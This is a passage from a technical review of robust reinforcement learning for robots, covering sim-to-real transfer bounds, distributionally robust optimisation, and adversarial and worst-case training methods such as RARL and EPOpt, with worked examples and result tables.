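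Without memory, a policy can't adapt to the environment it is in, and its worst loss can grow in proportion to H. Roboticists often provide memory with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. The theorems have little bearing on a policy like the Go1's walking network, whose only memory is its own last output.

They also assume that training finds the best of all history-dependent policies. Fujinami and colleagues note that finding this policy is generally intractable, even for linear systems with a quadratic cost. A recurrent network trained by gradient steps may therefore perform much worse than the policy in the theorem.

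Averaging can also encourage exploration when an engineer chooses a learning algorithm instead of a fixed policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies algorithms that repeatedly choose between two options with noisy rewards. An algorithm's loss grows as a power of the run length if it explores too little, but only logarithmically, though with a larger constant, if it explores more than necessary.

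An engineer with little data may fit a simulator in which too little exploration appears sufficient. Guo and colleagues average over many simulators, each fitted to resampled or simulated data. They prove that for long runs averaging selects at least as much exploration as a single fitted simulator would, and that it sometimes slows the growth of the loss from a power law to a logarithm. Their proof covers only sampling error, because it assumes that the data come from the deployment environment.

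### Irreversible mistakes and rare simulators

The guarantee fails if a mistake can be permanent. Chen and colleagues give an example that amounts to choosing one of M doors. In each simulator, a different door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and all the others lead to states with no reward and no exit. The policy can't identify the simulator before choosing, so it can do no better than pick at random. With ten doors, it loses about 90% of the possible return on average. Memory doesn't help because the policy gets information about the simulator only after it has chosen.

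A robot that can break a leg has the same problem. Chen and colleagues argue that many robot tasks satisfy the diameter condition, since a mechanical arm can return to an earlier position in a roughly constant time. Lu and colleagues' proof for learning by interaction relied on almost the opposite condition, the existence of a wrecked state that gives no further reward.

Too many simulators can also make the gap grow in proportion to the run length H, even if every mistake is reversible. Suppose a safe action earns ½ per step in every simulator, while a risky action earns 1 in one simulator and less than ¼ in all the others. With 4,005 simulators and runs of 1,000 steps, trying the risky action once loses about ¼ or more on average. The expected gain from finding the exceptional simulator is at most 500/4,005, or about 0.12, so the policy with the best average never tries the risky action.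 If the exceptional simulator matches the real environment, that policy earns 500 instead of a possible 1,000.

Optimising the worst-case return gives the same result, because trying the risky action lowers the return in the bad simulators. A policy that minimises its largest loss would instead try the risky action. If the rewards are not noisy, the policy loses at most ½ on a single trial, which reveals whether to continue.

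### Continuous parameters

Engineers usually draw friction and mass from continuous ranges, so the chance of drawing the exact real values is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore replace 1/M with ν(ε), the probability of drawing a simulator within a distance ε of the real environment. The bound becomes

C/ν(ε) + Lε,

where L limits how fast the trained policy's return changes between nearby simulators. C is again of order √H, apart from logarithmic factors, and also depends on D and on the complexity of the set.

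The condition on L isn't quite sufficient as stated. In the example with the risky action, the trained policy always takes the safe action and earns the same return in every simulator. L is then zero, and every simulator can count as close to the real one, yet the policy can still lose H/2. The argument works if the best achievable return also changes at a rate of at most L, and the last term then becomes 2Lε.

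Dividing by ν(ε) seriously weakens the theorem when there are many parameters. Suppose a simulator counts as close only if every parameter falls in the same tenth of its range as the real value. With three uniformly drawn parameters, ν is one in a thousand, and with twelve it is one in a trillion. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, criticise the theorem for requiring nearby simulators to have at least a constant probability, a condition they consider rare in continuous problems.

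Hu and colleagues study linear systems with noisy sensors and train a policy to minimise its largest loss instead of its average loss. This removes the division by ν. The gap grows as √(κH), apart from logarithmic factors, where κ measures the complexity of the simulator set. They also prove a lower bound that nearly matches in H. The policy still needs memory, but in stable systems a short record of recent observations and actions is enough to make accurate predictions. They still assume that the set contains the real system and that the system's deviations die out without any control, which excludes a pendulum balanced upright.

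Another way to improve the bound is to draw likely simulators more often. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* analyses a method that uses maximum likelihood to fit the sampling distribution to recorded transitions from the real machine. With enough data, the fitted distribution puts more than half its probability within any fixed distance of the true parameters. If the set of simulators is finite, the factor of M in the bound then falls below 2. In the example with D = 10, M = 10 and a million steps, the bound would fall from 127% of the largest possible loss to about 25%.

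The theorem gives no bound on how much data this takes. It also requires that the parameters can be identified from the recorded transitions. If a robot's feet never slipped while it was collecting data, many friction values may fit the record equally well, and the method can settle on any distribution over those values. With unlimited informative data, the distribution shrinks to a single simulator, and training on it is certainty equivalence.

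The theory still covers few of the conditions roboticists face. Xu and Tran (2026) say in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* that every known bound on the gap requires a finite set of actions, whereas most robots use continuous ones. The proofs for linear systems are an exception, but they don't cover a pendulum swinging up from rest, which is the task Xu and Tran study.

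### When no simulator is right

If the real environment is outside the set of simulators, the reference policy for distinguishable simulators still discards candidates until one remains, then relies on it for the rest of the run, even if it predicts badly. The domain-randomised policy may behave differently, but the proof no longer bounds its loss.

*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* proves that the gap in the real environment is at most the gap in training plus 4H²Δ, where Δ is the largest total variation distance between the real transition probabilities and the average of those in the fitted simulators. The theorem treats training as a single environment with averaged transition probabilities, as if the program drew new parameters at every step. It therefore doesn't cover a policy that gains by identifying which simulator it is in during a run.

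One kind of bound is informative only over long runs, and the other only over short ones. With D = M = 10, the bound for a real environment inside the set needs more than 1.7 million steps to be informative. Over a run that long, 4H²Δ in the other bound is below H only if Δ is less than about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, whereas a deterministic simulator with a slightly wrong mass has a Δ of 1.

The extra loss is much smaller if mistakes are reversible. When the policy can reach every state within D steps on average, being in one state instead of another can't be worth more than D in total reward. Moving Δ of probability therefore reduces reward by at most DΔ per step, so the best policy for a simulator within Δ of reality loses at most about 2DΔ per step in a long run. When D is 10 and Δ is 0.001, that is 2% of the largest possible reward. This calculation applies to a policy designed for one simulator.

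*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves a different kind of guarantee, for robots that must keep an expected total cost, such as the number of collisions, below a safety limit. A policy can meet this limit on average across simulators and still break it in the real environment. If the limit is 10 and a policy's cost is 5 in one simulator and 15 in another, the policy meets the limit on average but breaks it if the real environment resembles the second simulator. The paper gives an example in which a policy trained with domain randomisation breaks the limit even though every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality.

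Their bound doesn't require any simulator to be exact:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1−γ) × average mismatch.

Here the mismatch is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, and L limits how fast the expected future cost changes with the state. With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and an average mismatch of 0.001, the real cost is at most about 0.1 higher than the simulated average. The bound has no factor of M because it compares the same policy's costs in different environments, not its loss against the best policy in each.

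An engineer rarely knows L or the mismatch, so As and colleagues estimate the mismatch from simulation alone. At each step, they pass the same state and action to several randomly drawn simulators, measure how much the predicted next states vary, and add a multiple of that variance to the cost. Training then avoids situations where the simulators' predictions vary widely. The researchers prove that a policy that meets the limit with the added cost also meets it in the real environment, provided that the added cost is at least as large as the mismatch term in the bound.

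This condition depends on the simulators' predictions differing wherever they are wrong. If the simulators all leave out the springs in a robot's joints, their predictions may be very similar, and the added cost will be small however badly they predict the real robot's behaviour.

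## Choosing the size of the uncertainty set and its cost in nominal performance

A larger uncertainty set is more likely to contain the deployment environment, but a controller designed to protect against it usually performs worse under nominal conditions. For some problems an engineer can calculate both effects before deployment.

### A budget for simultaneous errors

In "The Price of Robustness", Bertsimas and Sim consider how to load the most valuable cargo under a weight limit of 4,000. There are 200 items with estimated weights between 20 and 29, and each true weight may differ from its estimate by up to 10%. They assume that at most Γ items reach their highest weight together, whereas a fully cautious planner would assume that every item is 10% heavier than estimated. They accept a selection if its estimated weight plus its Γ largest possible excesses stays within the limit.

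If more than Γ items turn out heavy, the load may still be legal, because other items are probably lighter than estimated. Suppose the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way. The chance of exceeding the limit is then at most about

1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n),

where n is the number of uncertain weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum typically grows as √n, and Γ only has to grow at the same rate.

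| Budget Γ | Bound on the chance of overload | Value of the load | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 5,592 | 0 |
| 14.1 | 17.6% | 5,557 | 0.63% |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.09% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 59.4 | 0.002% | 5,456 | 2.43% |
| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

A 0.57% chance of overload costs 1.54% of the value, less than a third of the price of complete protection.

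The saving depends on having many independent errors. To bring the bound down to 1%, the budget has to cover about 34 weights when 200 are uncertain, but about 9 when only 12 are, so a robot with twelve uncertain parameters gains little from a budget. Errors with a common cause are a bigger problem. A scale that reads 3% light on every item would overload the lorry despite a budget of 36.8, and a wet floor makes all four of a robot's feet slip at once.

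### How the guarantee falls with the radius

For sets built from a divergence, the fall in the guaranteed return has a simple approximation. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the return V under the nominal model. The dual formula for a Kullback–Leibler set maximises −λ log E[exp(−V/λ)] − λρ over λ. When ρ is small the best λ is large, and the logarithm is then close to −m/λ + s²/(2λ²). The expression becomes

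m − s²/(2λ) − λρ,

which is largest at λ = s/√(2ρ). Substituting this value gives

worst-case expected return ≈ m − s√(2ρ) = m − √(2ρ · variance).

With a standard deviation of 2 and a radius of ρ = 0.02, the guaranteed return is 0.4 below the nominal mean. This gap grows with the square root of ρ, so the guarantee falls fastest when ρ is small, and halving the gap requires a radius one quarter the size.

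*Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) proves this expansion and finds the next term, ρ/3 times the third central moment divided by the variance. In the earlier example of a 0.1 chance of 0 and a 0.9 chance of 10, with ρ = 0.0444, the first term gives a fall of 0.89 and both terms together give 1.01, compared with a true fall of 1. If the bad outcome has a probability of only 0.001, the first term gives 0.09 and the true fall is about 0.20. The approximation is therefore least reliable for rare disasters, which are often the reason for wanting a guarantee.

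Lam also covers runs of T steps in which the same altered distribution applies at every step. If the reward at each step is an independent draw with standard deviation s, the fall is about Ts√(2ρ). Over 100 steps, the fall in the example above is 40, although the standard deviation of the total is only 20. The fall grows in proportion to T because the same model error recurs at every step, while independent noise partly cancels, so the standard deviation grows only as √T.

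### What a little robustness costs

Robustness reduces the nominal return when the engineer switches to a more cautious policy. The fall in the guarantee is separate from this loss, because it occurs even if the policy is unchanged. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) shows that the loss in nominal return is very small at first as robustness increases from zero. The paper uses the penalty version of the problem, in which the adversary incurs a penalty of 1/δ for each unit of divergence, so δ = 0 means no robustness. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty and small δ, the robust objective is approximately the mean minus δ/2 times the variance.

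The best nominal decision is at the top of the mean-reward curve, where the curve is flat, so moving a distance proportional to δ away from it lowers the mean reward in proportion to δ². The variance is generally not at its minimum at that decision, so the same move reduces the variance in proportion to δ.

Suppose a robot can choose its degree of caution x and earns 10 − x² + (2 − x)Y, where Y is a random disturbance with a standard normal distribution. Caution lowers the average return and shields the robot from the disturbance. The best choice is x = 2δ/(2 + δ), with these results:

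| δ | Mean return | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 9.99 | 3.63 |
| 1 | 9.56 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 7.22 | 0.11 |

The first step reduces variance by 0.37 and mean return by less than 0.01, while the last reduces them by 1.67 and 2.33. The flat-top argument holds only near the nominal optimum. Further away, the mean falls ever more steeply and little variance is left to remove. Gotoh and colleagues see the same diminishing benefit in their experiments, though they prove nothing about large δ. The linear-quadratic trade-off also has this form, since its extra cost shrank as 1/c² when the adversary's penalty c grew.

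The result also requires concave rewards and a decision that can change smoothly. The robot with two gaits can't be slightly more cautious. If one floor in ten is slippery, the fast gait earns 9 on average and the slow gait 6.9. When the Kullback–Leibler radius passes 0.20, the robust choice switches from the fast gait to the slow one, and the nominal return drops by 2.1 at once.

Gotoh and colleagues tried the method on a portfolio of ten assets, with only 50 months of returns. Setting δ to 3 reduced the estimated variance of the investor's utility by 42% and the mean by 0.07%. In a medical classification problem, δ = 0.2 reduced the variance by 33% and raised the mean by 1.1%. They show that such gains in the mean are small and unreliable, and disappear as the data grow.

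### Confidence regions and resampling

One way to choose the radius is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence. If an action has 100 possible next states and the engineer has 1,000 samples, a Kullback–Leibler set then needs a radius of about 0.062. But a correct lower bound on the expected return of a fixed policy needs a radius of only about 0.0019, because the expected return is a single number. With that radius, the expansion gives m − 1.96s/√n, the lower end of the ordinary 95% confidence interval.

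*Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) proves this second kind of coverage, in the limit of large samples, for sets whose radius shrinks as 1/n. An engineer who picks a policy after looking at the data needs a bound that holds for all candidate policies at once, which requires a somewhat larger radius. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2016) develops a calibration for that case.

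The difference between covering a distribution and covering an expected value matters most for continuous quantities. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) point out in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that a Kullback–Leibler set centred on a finite sample contains no continuous distribution, whatever its radius. The interval for the expected return can still be valid, though it accounts only for sampling error.

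Confidence levels can also lead to excessive caution. In the portfolio problem, Gotoh and colleagues found that sets with 90%, 95% and 99% confidence corresponded to δ = 55, 58 and 63, whereas they judged values between 2 and 5 reasonable. On three later periods of 50 months each, the high-confidence portfolios had low variance but a much lower average utility. A confidence level measures only how often the set contains the truth, and doesn't account for how much that protection reduces performance in the problem at hand.

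Their alternative uses the bootstrap to draw many artificial datasets from the original one. It computes the robust decision for each dataset and each δ, then scores every decision on the original data. The engineer plots the average reward against its variance and stops increasing δ when reducing the variance further would lower the average too much. For the portfolio, choosing δ by the average alone would have given δ = 0, which means no robustness.

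According to *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021), the most popular method in practice is cross-validation, which scores decisions on data held back from the fitting. It requires solving the robust problem once for every split of the data, and some versions aren't guaranteed to converge to the right answer. Like the bootstrap, it reuses data from the training environment, so it accounts only for sampling error.

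### Wasserstein balls

Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so a ball around a finite sample can contain continuous distributions. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show how to choose the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with a given confidence. With that same confidence, the worst-case expected loss over the ball is an upper bound on the true expected loss for every decision, at any sample size.

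This radius shrinks slowly as the dataset grows. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) gives the rate as n^(−1/max(2,d)) for n samples of d-dimensional data. With one or two dimensions, four times as much data halves the radius. With the walking robot's 48 inputs, halving it would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ times as much data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adds that the certified radius may depend on unknown constants, whereas a radius chosen by rule of thumb loses the guarantee of containing the true distribution.

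Gao avoids the slow rate by not requiring the uncertainty set to contain the true distribution. Under conditions on the data and on the complexity of the decisions considered, a radius of order 1/√n is enough for the worst-case loss to bound the true loss, apart from an error of order 1/n. This works because the worst-case loss over a small ball is close to the average loss plus the radius times a measure of how sharply the loss varies with the data. Minimising the worst-case loss therefore favours decisions whose results change little when the data change slightly, and those decisions generalise better to new samples.

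That theorem covers a single decision and new data from the same source. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) applies Wasserstein sets to Markov decision processes, where a radius of 0 means trusting the data and a radius of 2 or more gives the classical worst case. It does not prescribe a radius between these values, but suggests choosing one by cross-validation or the bootstrap.

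### Sampled scenarios

An engineer can also draw simulators at random and design for the worst of them. Calafiore and Campi developed this *scenario approach* for control. For a convex problem with d adjustable numbers, about (2/ε)(log(1/β) + d) simulators are enough. With confidence 1−β, the design will do no worse than its computed worst case in all but a fraction ε of the simulators that the sampling distribution could produce. With ten adjustable numbers, ε = 1% and β = one in a million, the formula gives about 4,760 simulators. This number doesn't depend on how many parameters are uncertain, whereas checking every combination of their values takes more simulators with each added parameter.

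Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the formula doesn't apply to it. The engineer can still test the finished network on newly sampled simulators. If it succeeds in 299 out of 299, its failure rate across the sampling distribution is below 1% with 95% confidence.

These statements cover only 99% of simulators, and the real robot may belong to the remaining 1%. The approach becomes more cautious as the sample size N grows, because a larger sample includes more extreme combinations. With unlimited samples, it approaches the worst case over every simulator the distribution allows, however unlikely.

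### Moving the centre of the set

All of these methods lose a lot of nominal performance when the deployment environment is far from the nominal model, because the set has to be large enough to include both. With a small amount of deployment data, the engineer can instead centre the set on an estimate of the deployment environment. In the earlier example, with slip rates of 6% in training and 12% in deployment, a set centred on the training floor needs a radius of at least 0.06. After 1,000 steps on the deployment floor, a set centred on the new estimate needs a radius of only about 0.021, or two standard errors. With fewer than about 117 steps, two standard errors would be more than 0.06, so moving the centre wouldn't make the set smaller.

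*Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information* (Awad, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reduces the amount of data needed by using what the engineer already knows about how the simulator and the deployment environment are related. The method fits the transition probabilities to the deployment data by maximum likelihood, subject to a constraint such as a limit on the distance from the simulator, on the difference in average velocity, or on how much more likely any outcome can be than in the simulator. Alternatively, the engineer may know that only a few parameters differ, for example the payload but not the lengths of the legs. If d₀ parameters differ and there are n observations of every state-action pair, an uncertainty set with a radius proportional to √(d₀/n) contains the deployment environment with high probability.

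The bound on the resulting loss is proportional to √(d₀/n)/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.99 and a constant of 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 out of 100 would require about 100 million observations of each pair per differing parameter. The theorem supports the direction of the effect, but only experiments can measure its size.

Awad and colleagues' main experiment, on balancing a pole on a cart, compared sets of radius 0.1 around the new estimate with larger sets around the simulator. The larger sets led to poor policies in the target environment, as expected from the argument about stretching. But the researchers computed the limits in their constraints from the true target environment. The most successful constraint limited how much more likely each outcome could be, with the limit set to the true ratio plus 1. An engineer would have to estimate these limits, so the experiment shows the benefit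 of very good side information. The theoretical guarantee also assumes observations of every state-action pair, which a physical robot may be unable to collect safely. For pairs with no data, the method uses a default such as the simulator's probabilities.

### Objectives between the average and the worst case

An engineer can use a less pessimistic objective instead of shrinking the set. *Conditional value at risk* at level α is the average return in the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the worst case. If one floor in ten is slippery, half of the worst 20% of cases are slippery, so the fast gait scores 5 and the slow gait 6.5. The measure equals the worst expected return over all reweightings in which no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely. It is easy to estimate by simulation, though at α = 0.05 only one run in twenty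 contributes to the estimate. It doesn't bound the return in any single environment, because it can average a very bad case with milder ones.

Another compromise is to maximise w times the nominal return plus 1−w times the robust value. For Markov decision processes in which only the rewards are uncertain, Xu and Mannor (2006) showed how to compute every efficient compromise by linear programming. When the transition probabilities are also uncertain, the best compromise may require memory, and finding it is generally intractable. Memory can help because the weighted sum is in effect an average over two environments, and a policy with memory can often identify which one it is in.

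In *robust satisficing*, the engineer sets an acceptable return T instead of the size of the uncertainty set, and the method searches for the policy that achieves T under the largest mismatch. This suits an engineer who has a performance specification but no estimate of the simulator's error. With T = 8, only the fast gait qualifies, and it tolerates slippery floors in up to 20% of cases. With T = 6.5, the fast gait tolerates 35% and the slow gait 50%, so the method selects the slow gait. The method determines how much mismatch the policy can tolerate, but not whether the real environment stays within that limit.

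The table gives the point at which each rule switches to the slow gait, with one floor in ten slippery under the nominal model.

| Rule | What the engineer sets | The slow gait wins when |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over a Kullback–Leibler set | Radius ρ | ρ is above 0.20 |
| Conditional value at risk | Fraction α | α is below 0.30 |
| Weighted sum | Weight w on the nominal return | w is below 0.74 |
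| Robust satisficing | Acceptable return T | T is below 6.67 |

All four switches occur where the rule effectively treats a third of floors as slippery. In a problem this simple, the rules differ only in which number the engineer must supply. In larger problems they can lead to different policies, because they reweight many outcomes in different ways.

### Protection against implausible environments

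Critics of worst-case design object that it may prepare for an environment that could never exist. Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a drone. A gust can push it a short way in any direction, but common uncertainty sets let it jump to any state in one step. If the adversary can move 1% of the probability to a crash at every step and γ is 0.99, the drone loses about half its possible return, as in the earlier example of a trap, even if it hovers far from every obstacle. Keeping its distance therefore does little to improve its calculated return. Rectangular sets can also include impossible environments in which the same robot has a different mass in every state.

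Hwang and Hong respond by letting the adversary move probability only to neighbouring states, defined as those the nominal model can reach in one step under some action. The drone in open air is then nearly safe, and its value falls as it approaches a wall. They prove that learning with this smaller set converges as fast as ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. But because the nominal model defines the neighbours, a simulator without wind leaves out any state that only a gust could reach, and the set then excludes the event the engineer was worried about.

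A different defence is that the worst environment doesn't have to be realistic. In Gao's analysis, the adversary penalises decisions that are sensitive to small changes, and the test is how the decisions perform on new data. This defence is convincing for small sets, which also sacrifice little nominal performance, but weaker for the large sets that a real change of environment may require. For large sets, the expansions no longer hold, the loss of nominal performance can be high, and the policy depends largely on which environment is worst.

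Much of the disagreement is therefore about particular sets, which engineers can examine more easily in physical units. Few people could say whether a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.02 is plausible, but for a nominal slip rate of 6%, that radius allows rates of up to about 11%, which an engineer can compare with measurements from real floors.

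## Simulation experiments that train against the worst case

The robust Bellman equation requires a minimisation in every state, which nobody can carry out exactly for a neural network controlling a robot with continuous joint positions. Researchers have instead trained a second network to act as the adversary, or searched a limited number of simulators for the worst case. Both approaches have made policies more robust in simulation, but neither is proven to find the true worst case.

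### Alternating between a policy and an adversary

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trained one network, the policy, to control a simulated robot and another, the adversary, to push it. At every step both networks receive the state and act. The policy gets the usual reward and the adversary gets its negative. Training alternates between improving the policy for some rounds with the adversary fixed and improving the adversary with the policy fixed.

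The method treats modelling errors as extra forces. For example, higher friction under a foot acts like a force against the direction of motion. The maximum force corresponds to the radius. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, but an adversary with unlimited force can always make the robot fail, so the policy has nothing to learn from.

For a fixed policy π, let W contain every disturbance the adversary could apply, and let ŵ be the disturbance it has learned. Then

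V(π, ŵ) ≥ min { V(π, w) : w in W }.

The return against the trained adversary is therefore an upper bound on the robust value, whereas a guarantee needs a lower bound. The return equals the robust value only if ŵ is the worst disturbance, which training doesn't ensure. Gradient steps can stop at a disturbance that no small change would make more harmful, even if a very different disturbance would do more harm. Alternating between training the policy and the adversary can also cycle instead of converging. Hwang and Hong wrote in 2023 that adversarial training had succeeded empirically but still lacked a theoretical understanding.

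Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five standard tasks. The table gives the return of the best policy from each method when nothing disturbs the robot.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | Training with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | Centre of the pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah, a two-legged runner | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
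| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper, with one leg | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Two-legged walker | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

No policy can beat the best nominal policy in the nominal environment. The gains of 7 to 8% for the half-cheetah and the walker therefore mean that ordinary training hadn't found that policy. Training in difficult situations seems to have helped the optimiser, so these results can't be used to measure how much nominal performance a policy loses by being robust.

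To test for mismatch, Pinto and colleagues trained policies at one mass and one friction value, then tested them with both changed. For most combinations, the hopper and half-cheetah policies earned much more reward if they had trained with an adversary. The adversaries also learned sensible tactics. For example, when the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so that the pole would fall unless the cart sped up further. A push the other way would have been less effective, because the policy could have slowed the cart to steady the pole.

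### Policies that new adversaries can exploit

Three years later, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found that a single adversary did not reliably help. They explain why with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary sends wind from the north or the south. Suppose the robot can lean either way or stay upright, with these returns:

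| Posture | North wind | South wind | No wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Upright | 7 | 7 | 9 |

If the adversary always sends a north wind, the robot learns to lean north and earns 10. The adversary then switches to a south wind, the robot learns to lean south, and the cycle repeats. If training stops just after the robot has adapted, the reported return is 10 but the robust value is 0. The robot also keeps leaning when there is no wind. Staying upright has a robust value of 7, but it is never the best response to a fixed wind direction.

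An adversary that tossed a coin before each run would solve the problem, since leaning would then average 5 and staying upright 7. The usual adversary network can't do this. In each state it outputs one force, sometimes with fresh random noise at every step, and that noise largely cancels out over a run. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained several adversaries from different random starting points and drew one of them for each run. One can then specialise in north winds and another in south winds. (A policy with memory might identify the wind and lean into it, but theirs had none.)

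The experiments compared policies trained against one adversary with policies trained against three, using the hopper, the half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant", with ten random seeds for each method. Each adversary added its own commands to the robot's, at up to a quarter of the robot's maximum. Policies trained against one adversary did well against their own but very badly against adversaries from other seeds. Policies trained against three adversaries held up against all of them.

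The next test changed the robots' mass and friction. For the hopper, both varied between 0.7 and 1.3 times normal. For the other two robots, mass varied between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal and friction between 0.1 and 0.9. The domain-randomised policies had trained on exactly these ranges, while the adversarial policies had trained only on disturbed commands. A second set of eight tests gave different parts of the body different friction. The table shows average returns.

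| Training | Hopper, ranges | Hopper, new tests | Half-cheetah, ranges | Half-cheetah, new tests | Ant, ranges | Ant, new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,182 | 472 | 5,659 | 5,592 | 6,336 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 1,094 | 913 | 5,593 | 5,664 | 6,349 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 2,039 | 1,598 | 5,912 | 6,046 | 6,432 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 2,021 | 1,565 | 6,323 | 6,406 | 6,438 | 3,203 |
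| Domain randomisation | 2,662 | 1,636 | 3,864 | 3,656 | 6,743 | 3,613 |

Training against one adversary barely changed the return over the ranges or slightly lowered it. In the new tests it nearly doubled the hopper's return, but the populations did better in almost every column. The new tests are the fairer comparison because the researchers had tuned every method's settings on the ranges.

Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that Pinto's group got better results from one adversary because they chose by hand where it could push. Adding adversaries improved performance on the hopper's new tests only up to three. Beyond that, performance generally declined, possibly because more adversaries had to share a fixed amount of training.

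Domain randomisation beat the populations on the hopper and the ant but did far worse on the half-cheetah, where its policy did well at low friction and poorly elsewhere. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in optimisation and to the average objective, which lets a policy make up for poor scores in some conditions with high scores in others. Difficulties in optimisation fit the results better. The score over the ranges is an average over the conditions in which the policy trained, so the policy with the best average should have scored at least as high as the others. Domain randomisation scored 32% below ordinary training, so the optimiser did not find that policy. With a friction range of 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation produced the most robust half-cheetah policy of all.

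### Training against the worst few

Averaging over a population of adversaries gives little weight to the most harmful one, but training only against that one can make the policy too cautious if it represents something implausible. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) proposed a compromise in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*. Their method keeps m adversaries, estimates the policy's return against each, and selects the k with the lowest returns. It improves only those k, then trains the policy to maximise its average return against them. This is close to conditional value at risk at level k/m, with adversaries in place of environments.

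After training, they froze each policy and trained new adversaries to attack it. The returns below are on a normalised scale.

| Training | Hopper, undisturbed | Hopper, attacked | Half-cheetah, undisturbed | Half-cheetah, attacked | Walker, undisturbed | Walker, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| One adversary | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
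| Average over a population | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Worst k adversaries | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Training against the worst k adversaries gave the best result under attack on all three robots, with almost no loss when nothing disturbed them. The walker's undisturbed returns varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.44 for the new method. Training against a single adversary helped the hopper under attack but barely helped the other two robots, much as Vinitsky's group had found. The returns under attack are still upper bounds on the robust values, because the new adversaries also learned by gradient steps.

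In another test on the hopper, Dong and colleagues improved all m adversaries in each round instead of only the worst k. To their surprise, the resulting policy was much less robust, even against the worst adversary in its own group.

They also argue that about 1/ε sufficiently different adversaries are enough to approximate the worst case to within ε. But their theorem gives only the minimum number needed, so it doesn't show that this many are enough. A second theorem draws adversaries at random and assumes that the chance of landing within a distance ε of the worst one is at least proportional to ε. With all constants set to 1, about 300 adversaries would then give a 95% chance of getting within 0.01 of the worst case. That assumption is reasonable for an adversary with one adjustable number. With two, the chance typically shrinks as ε², and about 30,000 adversaries are needed. A neural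 network has thousands of adjustable numbers, so the theorems don't explain why a small group of adversaries worked.

### Finding the worst case among sampled simulators

Another approach looks for bad conditions among simulators with different physical parameters, without an adversary network. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) drew 240 simulators in each round of training and ran the policy once in each. The method ranks the runs by return, keeps the worst fraction ε, and uses those runs to improve the policy. It aims to maximise conditional value at risk at level ε. Setting ε = 1 keeps every run, which gives domain randomisation.

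The hopper experiments varied torso mass, ground friction, and the damping and inertia of the joints. The returns below come from a grid of test simulators.

| Runs used for training | Mean | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst half | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Worst fifth | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| Worst tenth | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst twentieth | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |
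| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |

Training on the worst tenth of runs lowered the mean by 5% compared with using every run, and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Using many simulators accounted for all of the increase in the mean and most of the improvement in the 5th percentile, while concentrating on the worst runs accounted for most of the improvement in the 10th percentile. Going from the worst tenth to the worst twentieth lowered the mean by a further 6% and barely changed the 5th percentile. At that setting, only 12 of the 240 runs contribute to each training update.

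Small values of ε also made learning unstable if used from the start, because training left out the successful runs the policy needed to learn from. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used every run for the first 100 rounds and only the worst fraction for the next 100. With only one run per simulator, an unlucky start in an easy simulator can also rank below a lucky start in a hard one, so the method trains partly against unlucky starts rather than hard simulators.

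A policy trained with the torso mass fixed and the other parameters varying still coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass had also varied in training. Robustness to one kind of error can therefore carry over to another, at least when both affect the robot's motion in similar ways.

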